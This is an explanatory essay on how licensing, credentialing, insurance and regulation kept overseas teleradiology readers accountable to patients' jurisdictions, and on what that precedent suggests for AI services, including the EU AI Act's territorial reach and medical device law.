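# Accountability for AI services delivered across borders: the precedent of teleradiology

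## Reading medical scans across borders: what happened and who was involved

In teleradiology, a hospital sends medical images electronically to a doctor at another site, who interprets them. The doctor is usually a radiologist, a physician who specialises in reading X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and CT scans (cross-sectional pictures that a computer builds from X-rays). The other site may be across town, but from about 2000 it was sometimes on another continent, and many American hospitals came to depend at night on radiologists in Sydney, Zurich or Bangalore.

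A doctor who misreads a scan in the patient's town answers to the local licensing board, courts and hospital, but a doctor overseas may answer to none of them unless someone arranges it. Licensing boards, insurers, courts and regulators have been making such arrangements for more than twenty years. Artificial intelligence (AI) services now raise a similar problem when a company in one country builds a system, a company in a second runs it, and the people it affects live in a third. How much the teleradiology record helps with AI depends on the details, starting with how scans were handled.

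### One scan, to Sydney and back

Nighthawk Radiology Services of Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, was the market leader in overnight reading, and its parent company had to explain the business to investors in NightHawk Radiology Holdings' *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2005. (The company thought its own name too generic to trademark. In lower case, a nighthawk service is any company that reads other hospitals' scans overnight.)

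Suppose a patient with a head injury reaches a small American hospital at two in the morning. A technologist takes a CT scan and orders a reading from Nighthawk by fax or through the company's software, with basic clinical details. The images travel over an encrypted internet connection to Sydney, Zurich or Coeur d'Alene, depending on the hour. There a quality-control employee confirms to the hospital that the images have arrived and uses the company's software to assign them to a radiologist. The radiologist must have a licence, which is a public authority's permission to practise medicine, in the patient's state, and must have passed the hospital's credentialing, its own check of a doctor's qualifications before it lets the doctor work for its patients.

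The radiologist interprets the images, dictates the findings and reviews the transcript. The quality-control employee proofreads the report, sends it to the doctor who requested it and confirms with the hospital that it arrived. In *Analog to Digital*, a history of the field, the retired Arizona radiologist Hunter recommends reporting emergency scans within 30 to 60 minutes of receiving the images, though a head-to-toe trauma scan can include 2,000 images and need at least an hour.

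The emergency doctor now has a preliminary or "wet" read, a quick interpretation that guides immediate treatment. The next morning a radiologist from the local group, the practice that holds the hospital's radiology contract, reviews the same images more thoroughly and signs an official interpretation, called the final or "dry" read. The final read enters the patient's record, and the group bills for it. If the two readings differ, the group can report the discrepancy to Nighthawk's quality-assurance staff.

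There were several reasons to pay for the second read. Medicare, the American federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, does not pay for most medical services performed outside the United States, so someone in the country had to do the read that was billed. Levy and Yu (2006), an MIT economist and a doctoral student who did several weeks of field research in India, add in *Offshoring Radiology Services to India* that the second read was a way to monitor the first. It also reassured local groups, who were afraid of losing control over their patients. The groups paid the overnight company themselves, at $50 to $80 per preliminary read according to Brice (2003) in *Globalization comes to radiology*.

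So the patient got no bill from Sydney and may well not have known that Sydney was involved. Even the local doctors did not always know where scans were read. In The New York Times' *Who's Reading Your X-Ray?* (2003), a staff radiologist at a hospital in State College, Pennsylvania, praises the service that reads the hospital's night scans, then asks "Is he actually in India?" on learning from the reporter where the reader works.

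### Why the night work left the country

Time zones mostly explain why American radiologists read emergency scans from abroad. When it is 2 a.m. in New York, it is 8 a.m. in Zurich and late afternoon or early evening in Sydney, so an American radiologist who moved to either city could read American emergency scans during the day and sleep at night.

The demand came from emergency rooms. American hospitals performed 34.1 million CT procedures in 2000 and 50.6 million in 2003, a rise of 14% a year, while the number of radiologists grew by about 1.5% a year, according to figures that NightHawk Radiology Holdings gave investors. Hospitals also wanted radiologists available around the clock. Levy and Yu describe a typical client whose emergency room produced perhaps half a dozen urgent images a night, too few to occupy a full-time night radiologist. The alternative was to wake one of the daytime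 radiologists at three in the morning, which risked errors and meant the practice lost much of that person's next working day. A nighthawk service combined the images from hundreds of hospitals, which kept its radiologists busy for a whole shift.

Levy and Yu conclude that the overnight companies competed through economies of scale and that cheap labour mattered little. The radiologists who read the scans worked in comfortable conditions. Nighthawk's office in Sydney looked out on the Opera House, and one radiologist whom Brice interviewed had used the work to move to Jerusalem.

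### Sydney, Minnesota and Bangalore

Remote reading is older than the overseas trade. According to Hunter, replacing film with digital images became practical for hospitals between 1996 and 2005. The University of Arizona's radiology department handled more than a million remote cases between 1997 and 2013, all from sites in Arizona and New Mexico. Accounts conflict on when overnight reading became an industry. *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, says the firm Nighthawk was operating in the early 1990s. Nighthawk's filing says it was formed in 2001, and Levy and Yu give the same year for the first American nighthawk firm, so the later date is almost certainly right.

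Nighthawk then grew quickly. It read about 100,000 studies (a study is one patient's examination) in 2002, and in late 2003 it expected to pass 300,000 for the year, with 16 American-trained radiologists in Sydney. It later added radiologists in Zurich. In 2005, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, American Medical News (2005) reported that it had 30 radiologists and 693 client hospitals as of June. By December it had 47 radiologists and 860 client hospitals, about 15% of all US hospitals, and its revenue had grown from $4.7 million in 2002 to $64.1 million.

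Its main rival, Virtual Radiologic, was started by three radiologists from the University of Minnesota and let its readers work anywhere with a broadband connection. In 2003 it had 18 readers, in places as far apart as Dresden, Hong Kong, Maui and Duluth, and expected to handle about 180,000 studies that year from some 200 hospitals. The Seattle Times' *U.S. doctors turn to outsourcing to help diagnose ills* (2004) found radiologists reading American scans in Israel and Lebanon too.

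Two businesses a few miles apart in Bangalore worked very differently. At one, Arjun Kalyanpur, who had trained at Yale and Cornell and held American board certification (the specialty's own qualification), read preliminary scans for dozens of American hospitals. Dawn reported that within six years the company he founded with Sunita Maheshwari, Teleradiology Solutions, had a staff of 118 and more than 70 American client hospitals. The other business belonged to Wipro, a large Indian outsourcing company. Its 12 radiologists had no American certification or licence. They drafted interpretations, which a licensed radiologist in the United States then edited and signed. A Wipro manager, Anup Raina, told Brice that the service was "like manual computer-aided diagnosis". Wipro planned to have 500 or more radiologists trained in India working this way before 2006.

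### The alarm, and the numbers behind it

American employers were offering radiologists an average of $317,000 a year, while an Indian radiologist who could read CT, MRI and ultrasound typically earned about $26,000.

Most of the anger fell on Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, which had worked with Wipro on sending images to Bangalore. One of its radiologists, Sanjay Saini, described plans for a reading centre there, and *Who's Reading Your X-Ray?* (Pollack, 2003) reported that he "was not prepared for the hate mail". The plan was more limited than its reputation suggested, though critics could point to its second stage. AuntMinnie's *Imaging passage to India sparks outsourcing controversy* reported that American-trained specialists willing to relocate would staff the centre at first, and that promising Indian radiologists would later train in Boston for two years and go back. James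 Thrall, the hospital's head of radiology, told Brice that nobody in Boston would move to Bangalore, even on the same salary, and that no outsider had ever interpreted a case for the hospital. Levy and Yu describe an unnamed major teaching hospital that wanted to rotate its own radiologists through a night reading room but dropped the idea after an outcry in 2003.

The worry lasted for several years. In February 2006 Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, wrote about the "dis-location" of medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. UCSF's *Medical outsourcing carries implications for health care policy and practice* reported that he expected a fight that would make the arguments over computer and car factories look like "a calm discussion over afternoon tea".

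Levy and Yu then counted about 15 radiologists in India reading American scans, compared with some 27,000 radiologists in the United States, and found no sign that anyone had lost work. They also reported that at least 1,000 American hospitals, about a fifth of the total, were buying overnight reads by 2005. This well-known figure includes hospitals whose overnight reader was elsewhere in the United States, though some observers took it to mean that the profession was under threat. Nighthawk's 300,000 studies in 2003 were roughly one in 1,400 of the 420.7 million imaging procedures that Americans had that year.

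When a scan did leave the United States, an American radiologist living abroad usually read it. Nighthawk's readers were typically US citizens who needed visas to work in Australia or Switzerland. All held American board certification and, on average, licences in 34 states. One Indian firm tried offering preliminary reads by Indian-trained doctors but gave up when it could not get malpractice insurance.

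In the early trade, doctors read scans from abroad but had trained and were licensed in the patient's country, and they usually held its passport. This matters a good deal for using teleradiology as a precedent, because it makes teleradiology an easier case than its reputation suggests, and much easier than that of a foreign provider with no prior tie to the patient's country.

### The trade in 2026

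Today's trade is larger, and much of it serves patients outside the United States. Everlight Radiology, with headquarters in London and Sydney, works for hospitals in Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. It has more than 800 radiologists in over 40 countries, who report on more than 2.5 million examinations a year for about 340 clients. Nighthawk read about an eighth as many examinations in 2003. Scans taken at night in one country still go to radiologists in places where it is daytime.

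Radiology Partners, the American group that now owns Virtual Radiologic, announced in August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Everlight (Radiology Partners, 2026), and in November that it had completed the purchase (Radiology Partners, 2026). The companies did not give a price, but AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners to acquire Everlight Radiology in $1 billion deal* cited a press report, based on anonymous sources, that put it at around $1 billion. Consolidation also continues within the United States, where RadNet has agreed to buy the teleradiology and staffing firm ONRAD and expects to close the deal in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *RadNet to Acquire Radiology Staffing Services Firm* (2026).

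Shortages of radiologists still drive the demand. The Royal College of Radiologists' *NHS spent record £1.4bn on short-term fixes to radiologist shortage* puts British spending on private teleradiology companies at £241 million in 2025, double the 2021 figure. John Slavotinek, president of the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists, told an RSNA session that the world teleradiology market was worth about $15.5 billion in 2024. Neither figure separates cross-border from domestic work, so they are best read as upper limits on the cross-border trade.

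Radiology Partners also intends to add an AI system to this chain. Its product Mosaic Drafting interprets the images and drafts a report, which a radiologist reviews and signs. The company plans to offer it to Everlight's radiologists once regulators in each market allow it. An American company's model could then draft the report on a scan of a patient in Leeds, and a doctor in Sydney could sign it. Wipro's arrangement in 2003 was much the same, except that a doctor in Bangalore wrote the drafts. Levy and Yu ended their 2006 paper by predicting that computers able to diagnose the simpler images would change the profession more than anything from Bangalore.

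### Who is in the chain

A single overnight read involves many parties, and most of them have a rough counterpart in an AI service. Here, "developer" means the organisation that builds an AI system, and "operator" means anyone who runs one or uses it on other people. Labels vary, and the EU's AI Act, for instance, calls the developer the "provider" and an organisation that uses the system a "deployer".

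| In teleradiology | What they do | Nearest counterpart in an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Has the scan and suffers if the reading is wrong | Affected person, who may never touch the system |
| Emergency doctor | Orders the read and acts on it | User |
| Hospital | Takes the scan and decides which doctors may work for its patients | Operator that uses the system on other people |
| Local radiology group | Buys the preliminary read, makes the final read and bills for it | The operator's own reviewers, if it has any |
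| Reading company | Recruits readers and routes scans to them | Operator that runs the system as a service, often also its developer |
| Reader | Interprets the scan under a personal licence | The AI system itself |
| Insurers | Cover malpractice claims; health insurers choose which reads to pay for | Liability insurers of the developer and the operator |
| Regulators | License doctors and set conditions for payment | AI, product-safety and data-protection authorities in each country concerned |

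The comparison with AI is weakest for the reader, the radiologist who interprets the scan. Many American states forbid companies to control a doctor's medical judgement, so Nighthawk treated its radiologists as independent contractors and told investors that it had no control over their interpretations. Whether or not that described the business accurately, a named, licensed person was responsible for every report. An AI developer can't plausibly disclaim control over its model in the same way, because it trained the model, and the model has no licence to lose. When a radiologist signs the AI's draft, as with Mosaic Drafting, a named person is still responsible, but many AI services have nobody in that role.

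In teleradiology, a doctor always stands between the person reading the scan and the patient. But someone who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain is both the user and the person affected, and no hospital has checked anything on their behalf.

In April 2006 James Borgstede, who chaired the board of the American College of Radiology, wrote to the *New York Times* in defence of licensing. He argued that patients want "recourse should an interpretive misadventure occur". When a scan crosses a border, recourse depends on who is licensed and by which authority, who is liable and in which court, and which regulator can audit work done in Sydney. The same three questions apply to an AI service whose developer, operator and users live under different governments. Nighthawk dealt with licensing by employing more than 40 people full time to obtain and renew its readers' licences and hospital permissions.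 Other legal questions were less settled. Five years after its founding, when it had 860 hospitals as customers, the company had to tell investors that no court or regulator had yet interpreted the law as it applied to its operations.

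## Whose licence a provider abroad must hold

When a radiologist in Sydney reads a scan of a patient in Ohio, either place could claim the work as medicine practised on its territory. The choice decides which authority can vet the doctor beforehand and discipline the doctor afterwards. A place-of-patient rule applies the law of the patient's location, so the doctor needs an Ohio licence, while a place-of-provider rule applies the law of the place where the doctor is established, so Australian registration is enough.

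American states mostly apply the place-of-patient rule. The European Union applies the place-of-provider rule to telemedicine between its member states, although Europe's radiologists asked for the place-of-patient rule.

### Forty-five licences in Sydney

States license doctors in the United States, so Nighthawk's readers had no national licence to apply for. In the summer of 2003, when alarm over Bangalore was at its height, the American College of Radiology (ACR) set up a task force on reading from abroad, whose members included James Thrall of Massachusetts General. In *Report of the ACR Task Force on International Teleradiology*, Moore, Allen and colleagues defended state licensing, arguing that a remote opinion affects a patient's care as directly as a local one. A state should therefore hold distant doctors to the same minimum standard as local doctors.

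That had been the College's position since 1994, when its council backed state boards that wanted to require licences of out-of-state doctors who sign official readings. The council made an exception for second opinions that a local doctor requests.

The rule was burdensome to obey. Laurie Gutstein, who read scans for Nighthawk in Sydney, had 45 state licences and privileges at more than 400 American hospitals, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiologists must tread carefully in legal mine field* (2005). She held that many as a precaution, because state laws differed. Diagnostic Imaging's *State laws vary in regulation of teleradiology execution* (2007), by a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reports that New Hampshire treated any radiologist who regularly read its scans from outside the state as practising there and required a full licence. New Mexico offered a cheaper telemedicine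 licence to doctors who already had a full licence elsewhere.

Mississippi required a licence but exempted an outside doctor whose opinion a Mississippi doctor had requested for an existing patient. Minnesota exempted consultations in which a Minnesota doctor kept the final say. A preliminary read for an emergency doctor arguably fits both exemptions, so a nighthawk reader might have needed no licence in either state. Oklahoma's legislature told its health board to base its teleradiology rules on the ACR's standard, but the board's rules omitted the standard's section on licensing and did not replace it.

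The place-of-patient rule was the norm, but it had gaps that nobody had tested in court. A company that promised hospitals overnight cover in most of the country could not risk being wrong about even one state, so it obtained the licences.

Moore and colleagues note that Medicare treats the place where the doctor interprets a scan as the site of the service. If a doctor in Sydney read a head scan from Ohio, Medicare would therefore refuse to pay, even though the Ohio board would consider the work done in Ohio and require a licence.

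### What the compact changed

Much of this expense came from forty-five boards checking the same medical degree and examination results, and the last of those checks can't have protected patients much.

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement among states that began operating in April 2017, removes much of the repetition. A doctor names one member state as the "state of principal license". That state verifies the doctor's record and issues a letter of qualification, and the other member states then issue their own licences based on that letter. Member states issued three licences through the compact in its first month and 3,633 in March 2026, according to MedTrainer, a company that sells compliance software to healthcare providers. By the middle of 2026, the compact had 44 member states, plus the District of Columbia and Guam.

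The process is fast. In the year to June 2025, member boards issued 49,818 licences this way, and about half of the doctors received every licence they had requested within a week, according to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *FY2025 Annual Report*. Before that, they needed a letter of qualification, which took up to 30 days for about half of them and longer for the rest. North Carolina joined in January 2026. In its first five months, nearly 1,400 doctors applied there through the compact and got their licences in under ten days on average, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *IMLC’s impact on NC* (2026).

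But the compact left the place-of-patient rule unchanged. There is no compact licence, so a doctor who wants to read scans from 45 states still needs 45 licences and pays for each. The text that the Iowa Legislature and the other members enacted affirms that medicine is practised where the patient is at the time of the encounter, which puts the doctor under that state's board. The compact made the rule easier to follow, but it also committed the member states to the rule more firmly than many of them had been before.

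A doctor who lives abroad can probably use the compact too. Under the version in the Arizona State Legislature's *32-3241. Medical licensure compact*, the principal state can be where the doctor lives, where at least a quarter of the doctor's practice takes place, or where the employer is located. If none of these applies, it can be the doctor's state of residence for federal income tax. An American in Sydney who works for an Idaho company could therefore name Idaho if she already had a full Idaho licence. Nighthawk treated its radiologists as independent contractors, so they might have had to rely on the tax clause.

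The compact's member boards share disciplinary records, and if the principal state revokes or suspends a licence, the doctor's other compact licences automatically take on the same status. In the year to June 2025, boards took 83 actions against licences held by 45 doctors, bringing the total since 2017 to 200 actions against 87 of the more than 45,000 doctors who have used the system. This low rate is weak evidence that the oversight works, because the compact only admits doctors with clean records.

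A state's membership in the compact also depends on its politics. The State of Michigan's *March 19 2026 All Providers LARA License Updates* (2026) records that the state's doctors were due to lose the ability to renew their compact licences after 28 March 2026, and that on 26 March the governor signed the law that kept Michigan in the compact.

### Europe puts the doctor's country in charge

Article 3(d) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/24/EU on the application of patients’ rights in cross-border healthcare* (2011) defines the country of treatment as the one where the patient receives care, except that telemedicine counts as taking place in the provider's country of establishment. Under Article 4, care must follow the law and quality standards of the country of treatment. Finnish law therefore governs the reading when a radiologist in Helsinki reads a scan from Lisbon.

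The European Commission's staff paper *On the applicability of the existing EU legal framework to telemedicine services* (2012) considers an eye clinic that wants to treat patients across two borders by video link. The clinic's doctors need to satisfy only their own country's accreditation rules, because the EU's directive on professional qualifications, which lets a host country make demands on visiting doctors, applies only when the doctor physically moves. The paper lists teleradiology among the services it covers.

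The *ESR white paper on teleradiology* (2014), from the European Society of Radiology, asks for the country where the patient has the scan to regulate the reading. It notes, however, that under EU law a teleradiologist answers to the registration authorities of the country where he or she does the reading. The society also wanted other safeguards, including EU-wide accreditation of teleradiology companies and proof that a reader can write a clear report in the patient's language.

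For years the rule was based on the directive's wording and the opinion of Commission staff, until the Court of Justice settled the point on 11 September 2025 in case C-115/24. A German company sold clear dental aligners to patients in Austria. An Austrian dentist examined each patient, scanned the jaw and sent the scans to Germany, where the company planned the treatment. The Austrian Dental Chamber asked the courts to stop the dentist from taking part because the company had no Austrian licence.

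According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court held that telemedicine means care given "exclusively via information and communication technologies" by a provider in another member state, without the patient and provider ever being in the same place. The company's remote work fell under German law and needed no Austrian licence, while the dentist's in-person work remained under Austrian law. Apart from the aligners, the arrangement is the same as in cross-border teleradiology, where a local professional produces the images and a foreign one interprets them.

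The limits of the rule are still in dispute. Germany bans most advertising for remote treatment unless accepted professional standards make a personal consultation unnecessary. A German platform offered prescriptions for erectile dysfunction and other conditions based on an online questionnaire, which doctors in Ireland reviewed without speaking to the patient. In March 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the advertising ban can stand when the doctors are established in another member state, according to Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026). If the ban survives, a country that cannot require doctors abroad to hold its licence could still use advertising rules to stop their service from finding patients there.

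Buyers can also require more than the law does. In the *ESR teleradiology survey* (2016), 26.8% of the radiologists who answered a question about quality checks reported that off-site readers had to be registered in the respondent's own country. The survey did not separate foreign readers from domestic ones, so the figure can't show how often hospitals require readers abroad to register locally.

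Britain, now outside the European Union, relies on the General Medical Council's specialist register, which lists doctors qualified to work as consultants. The Royal College of Radiologists expects those who report British scans to be on it, wherever they work. Australia also requires doctors who treat Australian patients from abroad to register locally. *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine*, by the Australian law firm Hall & Wilcox, contrasts this requirement with the European ruling. A company like Everlight, which reads scans for hospitals in Britain, Ireland and Australia, therefore works under both the European rule and local registration rules.

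The European rule depends on conditions that are rare elsewhere. EU countries recognise one another's medical training because they agreed minimum standards for it. The 2011 directive requires the doctor's country to run complaints procedures that foreign patients can use and to ensure that providers have liability insurance or something equivalent. One court can overrule any member state that ignores these rules. The patient in Lisbon must still take a complaint about the doctor to Finland, and a company can set up in whichever country supervises least. None of the guarantees cover a doctor reading scans in Bangalore, and the white paper notes that no specific framework exists for readings done outside the EU.

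### Why the task force wanted a licence

Moore and colleagues assessed each way an American scan might reach a reader abroad. In their scenarios, the key questions are whether the reader has a licence in the patient's state and whether the hospital has credentialed the reader.

| Who reads from abroad | Licensed in the patient's state? | Credentialed by the hospital? | Task force's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
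| A member of the local group, who rotates to the group's own office overseas and reads only for the group | Yes | Yes | No objection |
| The same person, also reading for small groups near home | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| The same person, reading for practices across the United States | Yes | Yes | Acceptable, with suitable liability cover and documented quality checks |
| An employee of a company that only sells readings | Yes | Yes | Acceptable, on similar conditions |
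| An employee of such a company | Yes | No | Not acceptable |
| An employee of such a company | No | No | Not acceptable |

Distance alone did not matter to the task force. It accepted, for example, a radiologist from a large American city who rotates to Abu Dhabi every month. It also accepted Nighthawk's model, but wanted practices that used such a company to think about how to inform patients and referring doctors.

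The reason for insisting on a licence was practical. A doctor in another country may have no American assets, may ignore an American judgment, and cannot easily be made to attend a trial. Contracts help only as far as someone can enforce them. The task force concluded that "the strongest jurisdictional leverage in dealing with out-of-country providers is licensure". If a doctor abroad lets promised insurance lapse or refuses to answer a subpoena, the state board may have grounds to suspend the licence. The doctor can then no longer lawfully earn money from that state's patients, even if no authority in the doctor's own country acts.

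That convincingly explains why licensing works across a border when so little else does. But licensing depends on the doctor wanting to keep reading American scans, so it is weakest against someone about to retire or change markets. As the task force concedes, suspending a licence also does nothing to compensate the patient for their losses.

The task force also worried that trade law might prevent states from using licensing to regulate providers abroad. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, states could keep licensing laws that predated it, but a later amendment might count as a new restriction and be open to challenge from Canada or Mexico. The task force found no case on the point and called the concern theoretical.

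### Does licensing protect patients or incomes?

Radiologists wrote the ACR's report, which invites the suspicion that it served their own interests. In a *New York Times* column in April 2006, David Leonhardt argued that American radiologists had escaped the foreign competition that factory workers faced because they had the political power to block it. Borgstede answered for the profession the same month, in the letter about patients' "recourse".

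Both had a point, but they were partly talking about different things. Recourse requires the reader to hold a licence in the patient's state, but not to have trained in America. A separate condition kept Indian radiologists out, since states generally granted a licence only after a period of residency training in the United States or Canada. A radiologist with twenty years' experience in Bangalore could not meet that condition without leaving. Britain keeps a local register without this barrier, because specialists who trained abroad can join by proving that their training and experience are equivalent.

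The gap between Indian and American pay meant there was an income to protect, but Levy and Yu's findings make it harder to say how much the licensing rules protected it. The tiny number of readers they found in India could support Leonhardt's argument, if it shows that the barrier worked. However, the overnight companies did not depend on cheap labour, and the Indian firm that tried using Indian-trained doctors gave up because of malpractice insurance. An insurer has no obvious interest in American radiologists' salaries. It may just have disliked a risk it couldn't price, or it may have doubted that a jury would forgive an unlicensed reader, in which case the licensing rules did have an effect, though an indirect one.

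The place-of-patient rule is defensible, but the training condition attached to it appears to have been at least partly protectionist. The compact strengthens the case for separating the rule from the condition, because state boards removed most of the paperwork of multiple licences in a few years without lowering any standard. The paperwork they removed had therefore never been necessary for safety.

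### The EU's AI Act follows the user

For AI, the European Union has chosen something close to the American states' position. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Under Article 2, it applies to developers who put a system on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are based, and to operators established in the EU. It also applies to developers and operators in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

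The clause on output was written with outsourcing in mind. The Act's preamble describes a European firm that hires a contractor abroad to do work with an AI system. The contractor receives data lawfully sent from Europe, runs the system in its own country and returns the results. The system is not sold in Europe, but its use affects people there. The Sydney reading room works in the same way, receiving images and sending back reports.

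A Finnish radiologist who reads a Portuguese scan answers to Finland, while an American company whose software reads it answers to the EU's rules. The two positions are largely compatible. The AI Act is the same law throughout the Union, so a developer that satisfies it in Finland may sell in Portugal without a second approval, much as the Finnish doctor may read Portuguese scans without a second licence. The place-of-user rule applies only at the Union's outer border, where there is no common standard. American states likewise shared no common standard with Australia when they required a radiologist in Sydney to hold a state licence, but they also applied the rule to each other's doctors.

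A place-of-user rule also leaves exports outside the exporting country's law. If a European developer sells a system only in Kenya, for example, the AI Act's duties for developers do not apply, because the system has not been put on the EU market. A place-of-provider rule would at least have given Kenyan users the protection of the European regulator. Instead, they depend on the laws Kenya has enacted and can enforce.

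The AI Act's heaviest duties have also been delayed. They apply to "high-risk" systems and include risk management, documentation and human oversight. They were to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which in the 2024 text include medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply. Until December 2027, though, a foreign company whose system triages European emergency patients has few duties under the Act itself that resemble a licence condition.

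### How a firm can stay outside

A developer cannot avoid the rules by moving its servers, or the whole company, out of Europe, because Article 2 depends on where the output is used. The simplest lawful way to avoid them is to leave the market by blocking European users and forbidding European use in its terms. Meta did something like this in 2024 with the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models, whose weights it published for download. The licence excluded companies based in the EU and people living there, but allowed Europeans to use other firms' products built on the models as end users. Meta blamed an unpredictable European regulatory environment.

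Contract terms that forbid European use are fair when the developer means them, but they become a way to avoid the law when the developer knows that European customers use the service anyway. The law's wording is open to argument here, because Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the Union, while the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" there. Under the preamble's wording, a developer whose contract forbade European use could argue that it never intended any. If a court followed Article 2 literally, the developer's intention would not matter, but the court would then have to hold some developers responsible for customers they had tried to keep out.

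Suppose a company in a third country has its AI system assess a European's job application. An employee there reads the assessment and writes a recommendation in their own words, which is all the European client receives. It is open to dispute whether the AI system's "output" has been used in the Union.

In teleradiology, Wipro's radiologists in Bangalore, who had no American licences, wrote draft reports that a licensed American signed, so the drafts never reached a hospital under the names of the people who wrote them. A regulator that wants to stop AI providers from relying on a signature in the same way would have to determine how much the person signing contributed, and the AI Act does not spell out a test for that.

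### Clearing a product instead of licensing a person

Medical software is already subject to a firmer rule than the AI Act. Under Article 6 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, a device offered online to someone in the Union must meet the same requirements as one sold in a shop. A device used to provide a diagnostic or therapeutic service to people in the Union over the internet must also comply, even if the company using it never sells it there. An American firm that ran its own software on scans from a hospital in Lyon and sent back only the results would need European certification for the software.

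The same article lets a member state order an online provider to cease its activity on public health grounds, which is roughly the closest device law comes to suspending a licence. The article does not affect national law on the practice of medicine, so a doctor involved in the service may also need separate permission.

The American system is similar: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear software that analyses medical images before a company may market it. In both systems the authority examines a product for a stated purpose, so a program may be cleared only to detect bleeding in the brain. Device law is stricter than licensing in this respect, because a licence is much broader. Ohio does not assess whether a radiologist it has licensed is good at reading wrist scans, and leaves that to the hospital's credentialing.

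The weakness of device law is that it depends on what the manufacturer intends. European and American law both define a medical device by its intended purpose, which they judge largely from the maker's own labels, instructions and advertising. A company whose general chatbot will discuss a photograph of an X-ray can state that the product is not for diagnosis and, at least arguably, stay outside device law. A doctor could not avoid the licensing laws by telling patients that her opinions on their X-rays were for information only. For general-purpose AI, this is a bigger gap than any in the AI Act's territorial clause, because domestic and foreign developers alike can use it.

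### Licences for software

A few governments have started to treat AI a little more like a practitioner. In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. A state office that can relax rules for supervised AI trials did so for this service. The service checks that the patient is physically in Utah, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. It does not renew painkillers or drugs for attention disorders.

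Utah's permission looks much like a junior doctor's permit, with a limited scope, a period of supervision and a territory. It also follows the place-of-patient rule, so the company would need a new agreement to renew a prescription for someone in Nevada. But Utah gave the permission to one company for one task, without examining the system's general competence, and patients have no register where they can look the system up. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would go further and let an AI system count as a practitioner that can prescribe, if the state authorises it and the FDA has cleared it.

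Other laws are meant to keep AI out of the licensed role. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy on its own. Since January 2026 California has prohibited developers and operators from implying, through titles or phrases in advertising or the system's replies, that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the state's professional licensing boards have jurisdiction.

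The California law raises a harder version of the problem the ACR's task force faced in 2003. The state's medical board can suspend the Californian licence of a radiologist in Sydney, ending her work for the state's patients the same day, but a chatbot company in Sydney has no such licence to suspend. The board would need a court order against the company and someone in Australia willing to enforce it, unless the company had staff, money or customers in California that it did not want to lose.

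## Insurers, hospitals and payers as gatekeepers

Laurie Gutstein, the Nighthawk radiologist in Sydney with 45 state licences, also had privileges at more than 400 American hospitals, meaning that each hospital had given her permission to do particular work for its patients. Roughly nine times as many hospitals as states had checked her record.

Hospitals, malpractice insurers and the programmes that paid for scans had much of the control over doctors abroad, though they could not license anybody. They could also act where licensing law had gaps. In Mississippi and Minnesota, a preliminary reading of a scan for an emergency doctor arguably needed no licence, but a hospital could still turn away a reader it had not vetted, and an insurer could refuse to cover one.

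### How a hospital admits a distant doctor

A radiologist who wants to read scans for a hospital applies to its medical staff office. In a process called credentialing, the office gathers evidence of the applicant's degree, specialist training, licences and insurance, and confirms it with whoever issued it. Doctors on the hospital's staff then review the file and recommend which work to allow, perhaps CT scans but not mammograms. The hospital's governing body grants or refuses permission to do that work, known as privileges. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the criteria are character, competence, training, experience and judgement, and a specialty certificate is never enough by itself.

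Hospitals have a financial reason to check who reads their scans. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Choosing teleradiology provider proves complex* (2007), two health lawyers, Possanza and Murphy, warn that a hospital may be liable for negligence if it hires a reading company without credentialing the readers or checking their licences. The hospital's own liability insurance may not apply if it has helped someone practise medicine without a licence.

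Diagnostic Imaging's *Night moves* (2003) describes getting a hospital's approval to read its scans as "often tedious and lengthy", and a nighthawk reader went through it hundreds of times. Arjun Kalyanpur, who ran the overnight service in Bangalore, advised practices in a hurry to ask their hospital for limited telemedicine privileges instead. Some hospitals accepted a reading company's own checks if the company was accredited by the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals. Possanza and Murphy thought such hospitals should check that payers would accept this too.

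In 2011 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, made the shortcut official. It had first proposed to let one hospital rely on another hospital's checks, and after public comments it extended the idea to telemedicine companies. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets a hospital's medical staff rely on such a company's decisions about its doctors when recommending privileges. People in the trade call this credentialing by proxy. MedPro's *Risk Perspectives in Telehealth*, a guide from a malpractice insurer, sets out the conditions:

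- The hospital and the distant site have a written agreement.
- The distant site is a telemedicine company or a hospital that participates in Medicare.
- The doctor already has privileges at the distant site, which gives the hospital a current list of them.
- The doctor holds a licence that the patient's state has issued or recognises.
- The hospital carries out an internal review of its own.

Credentialing by proxy can cut the time before a new service starts from several months to several days, according to *Telemedicine Credentialing by Proxy* (2018) by the law firm Foley & Lardner. A parallel rule covers critical access hospitals, the small rural hospitals that could least afford their own night radiologist.

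Like the licensing compact, the proxy rule lets many institutions rely on one check. In the compact, a state board does the check and earns nothing from the doctor's later work, whereas under the proxy rule a reading company can vouch for the readers whose work it sells. The main safeguard is that the hospital remains responsible. Its governing body still grants the privileges, and must use the contract to ensure that the company's services let the hospital meet Medicare's conditions. Because hospitals must meet those conditions to take part in Medicare, a government requirement backs this private gatekeeping.

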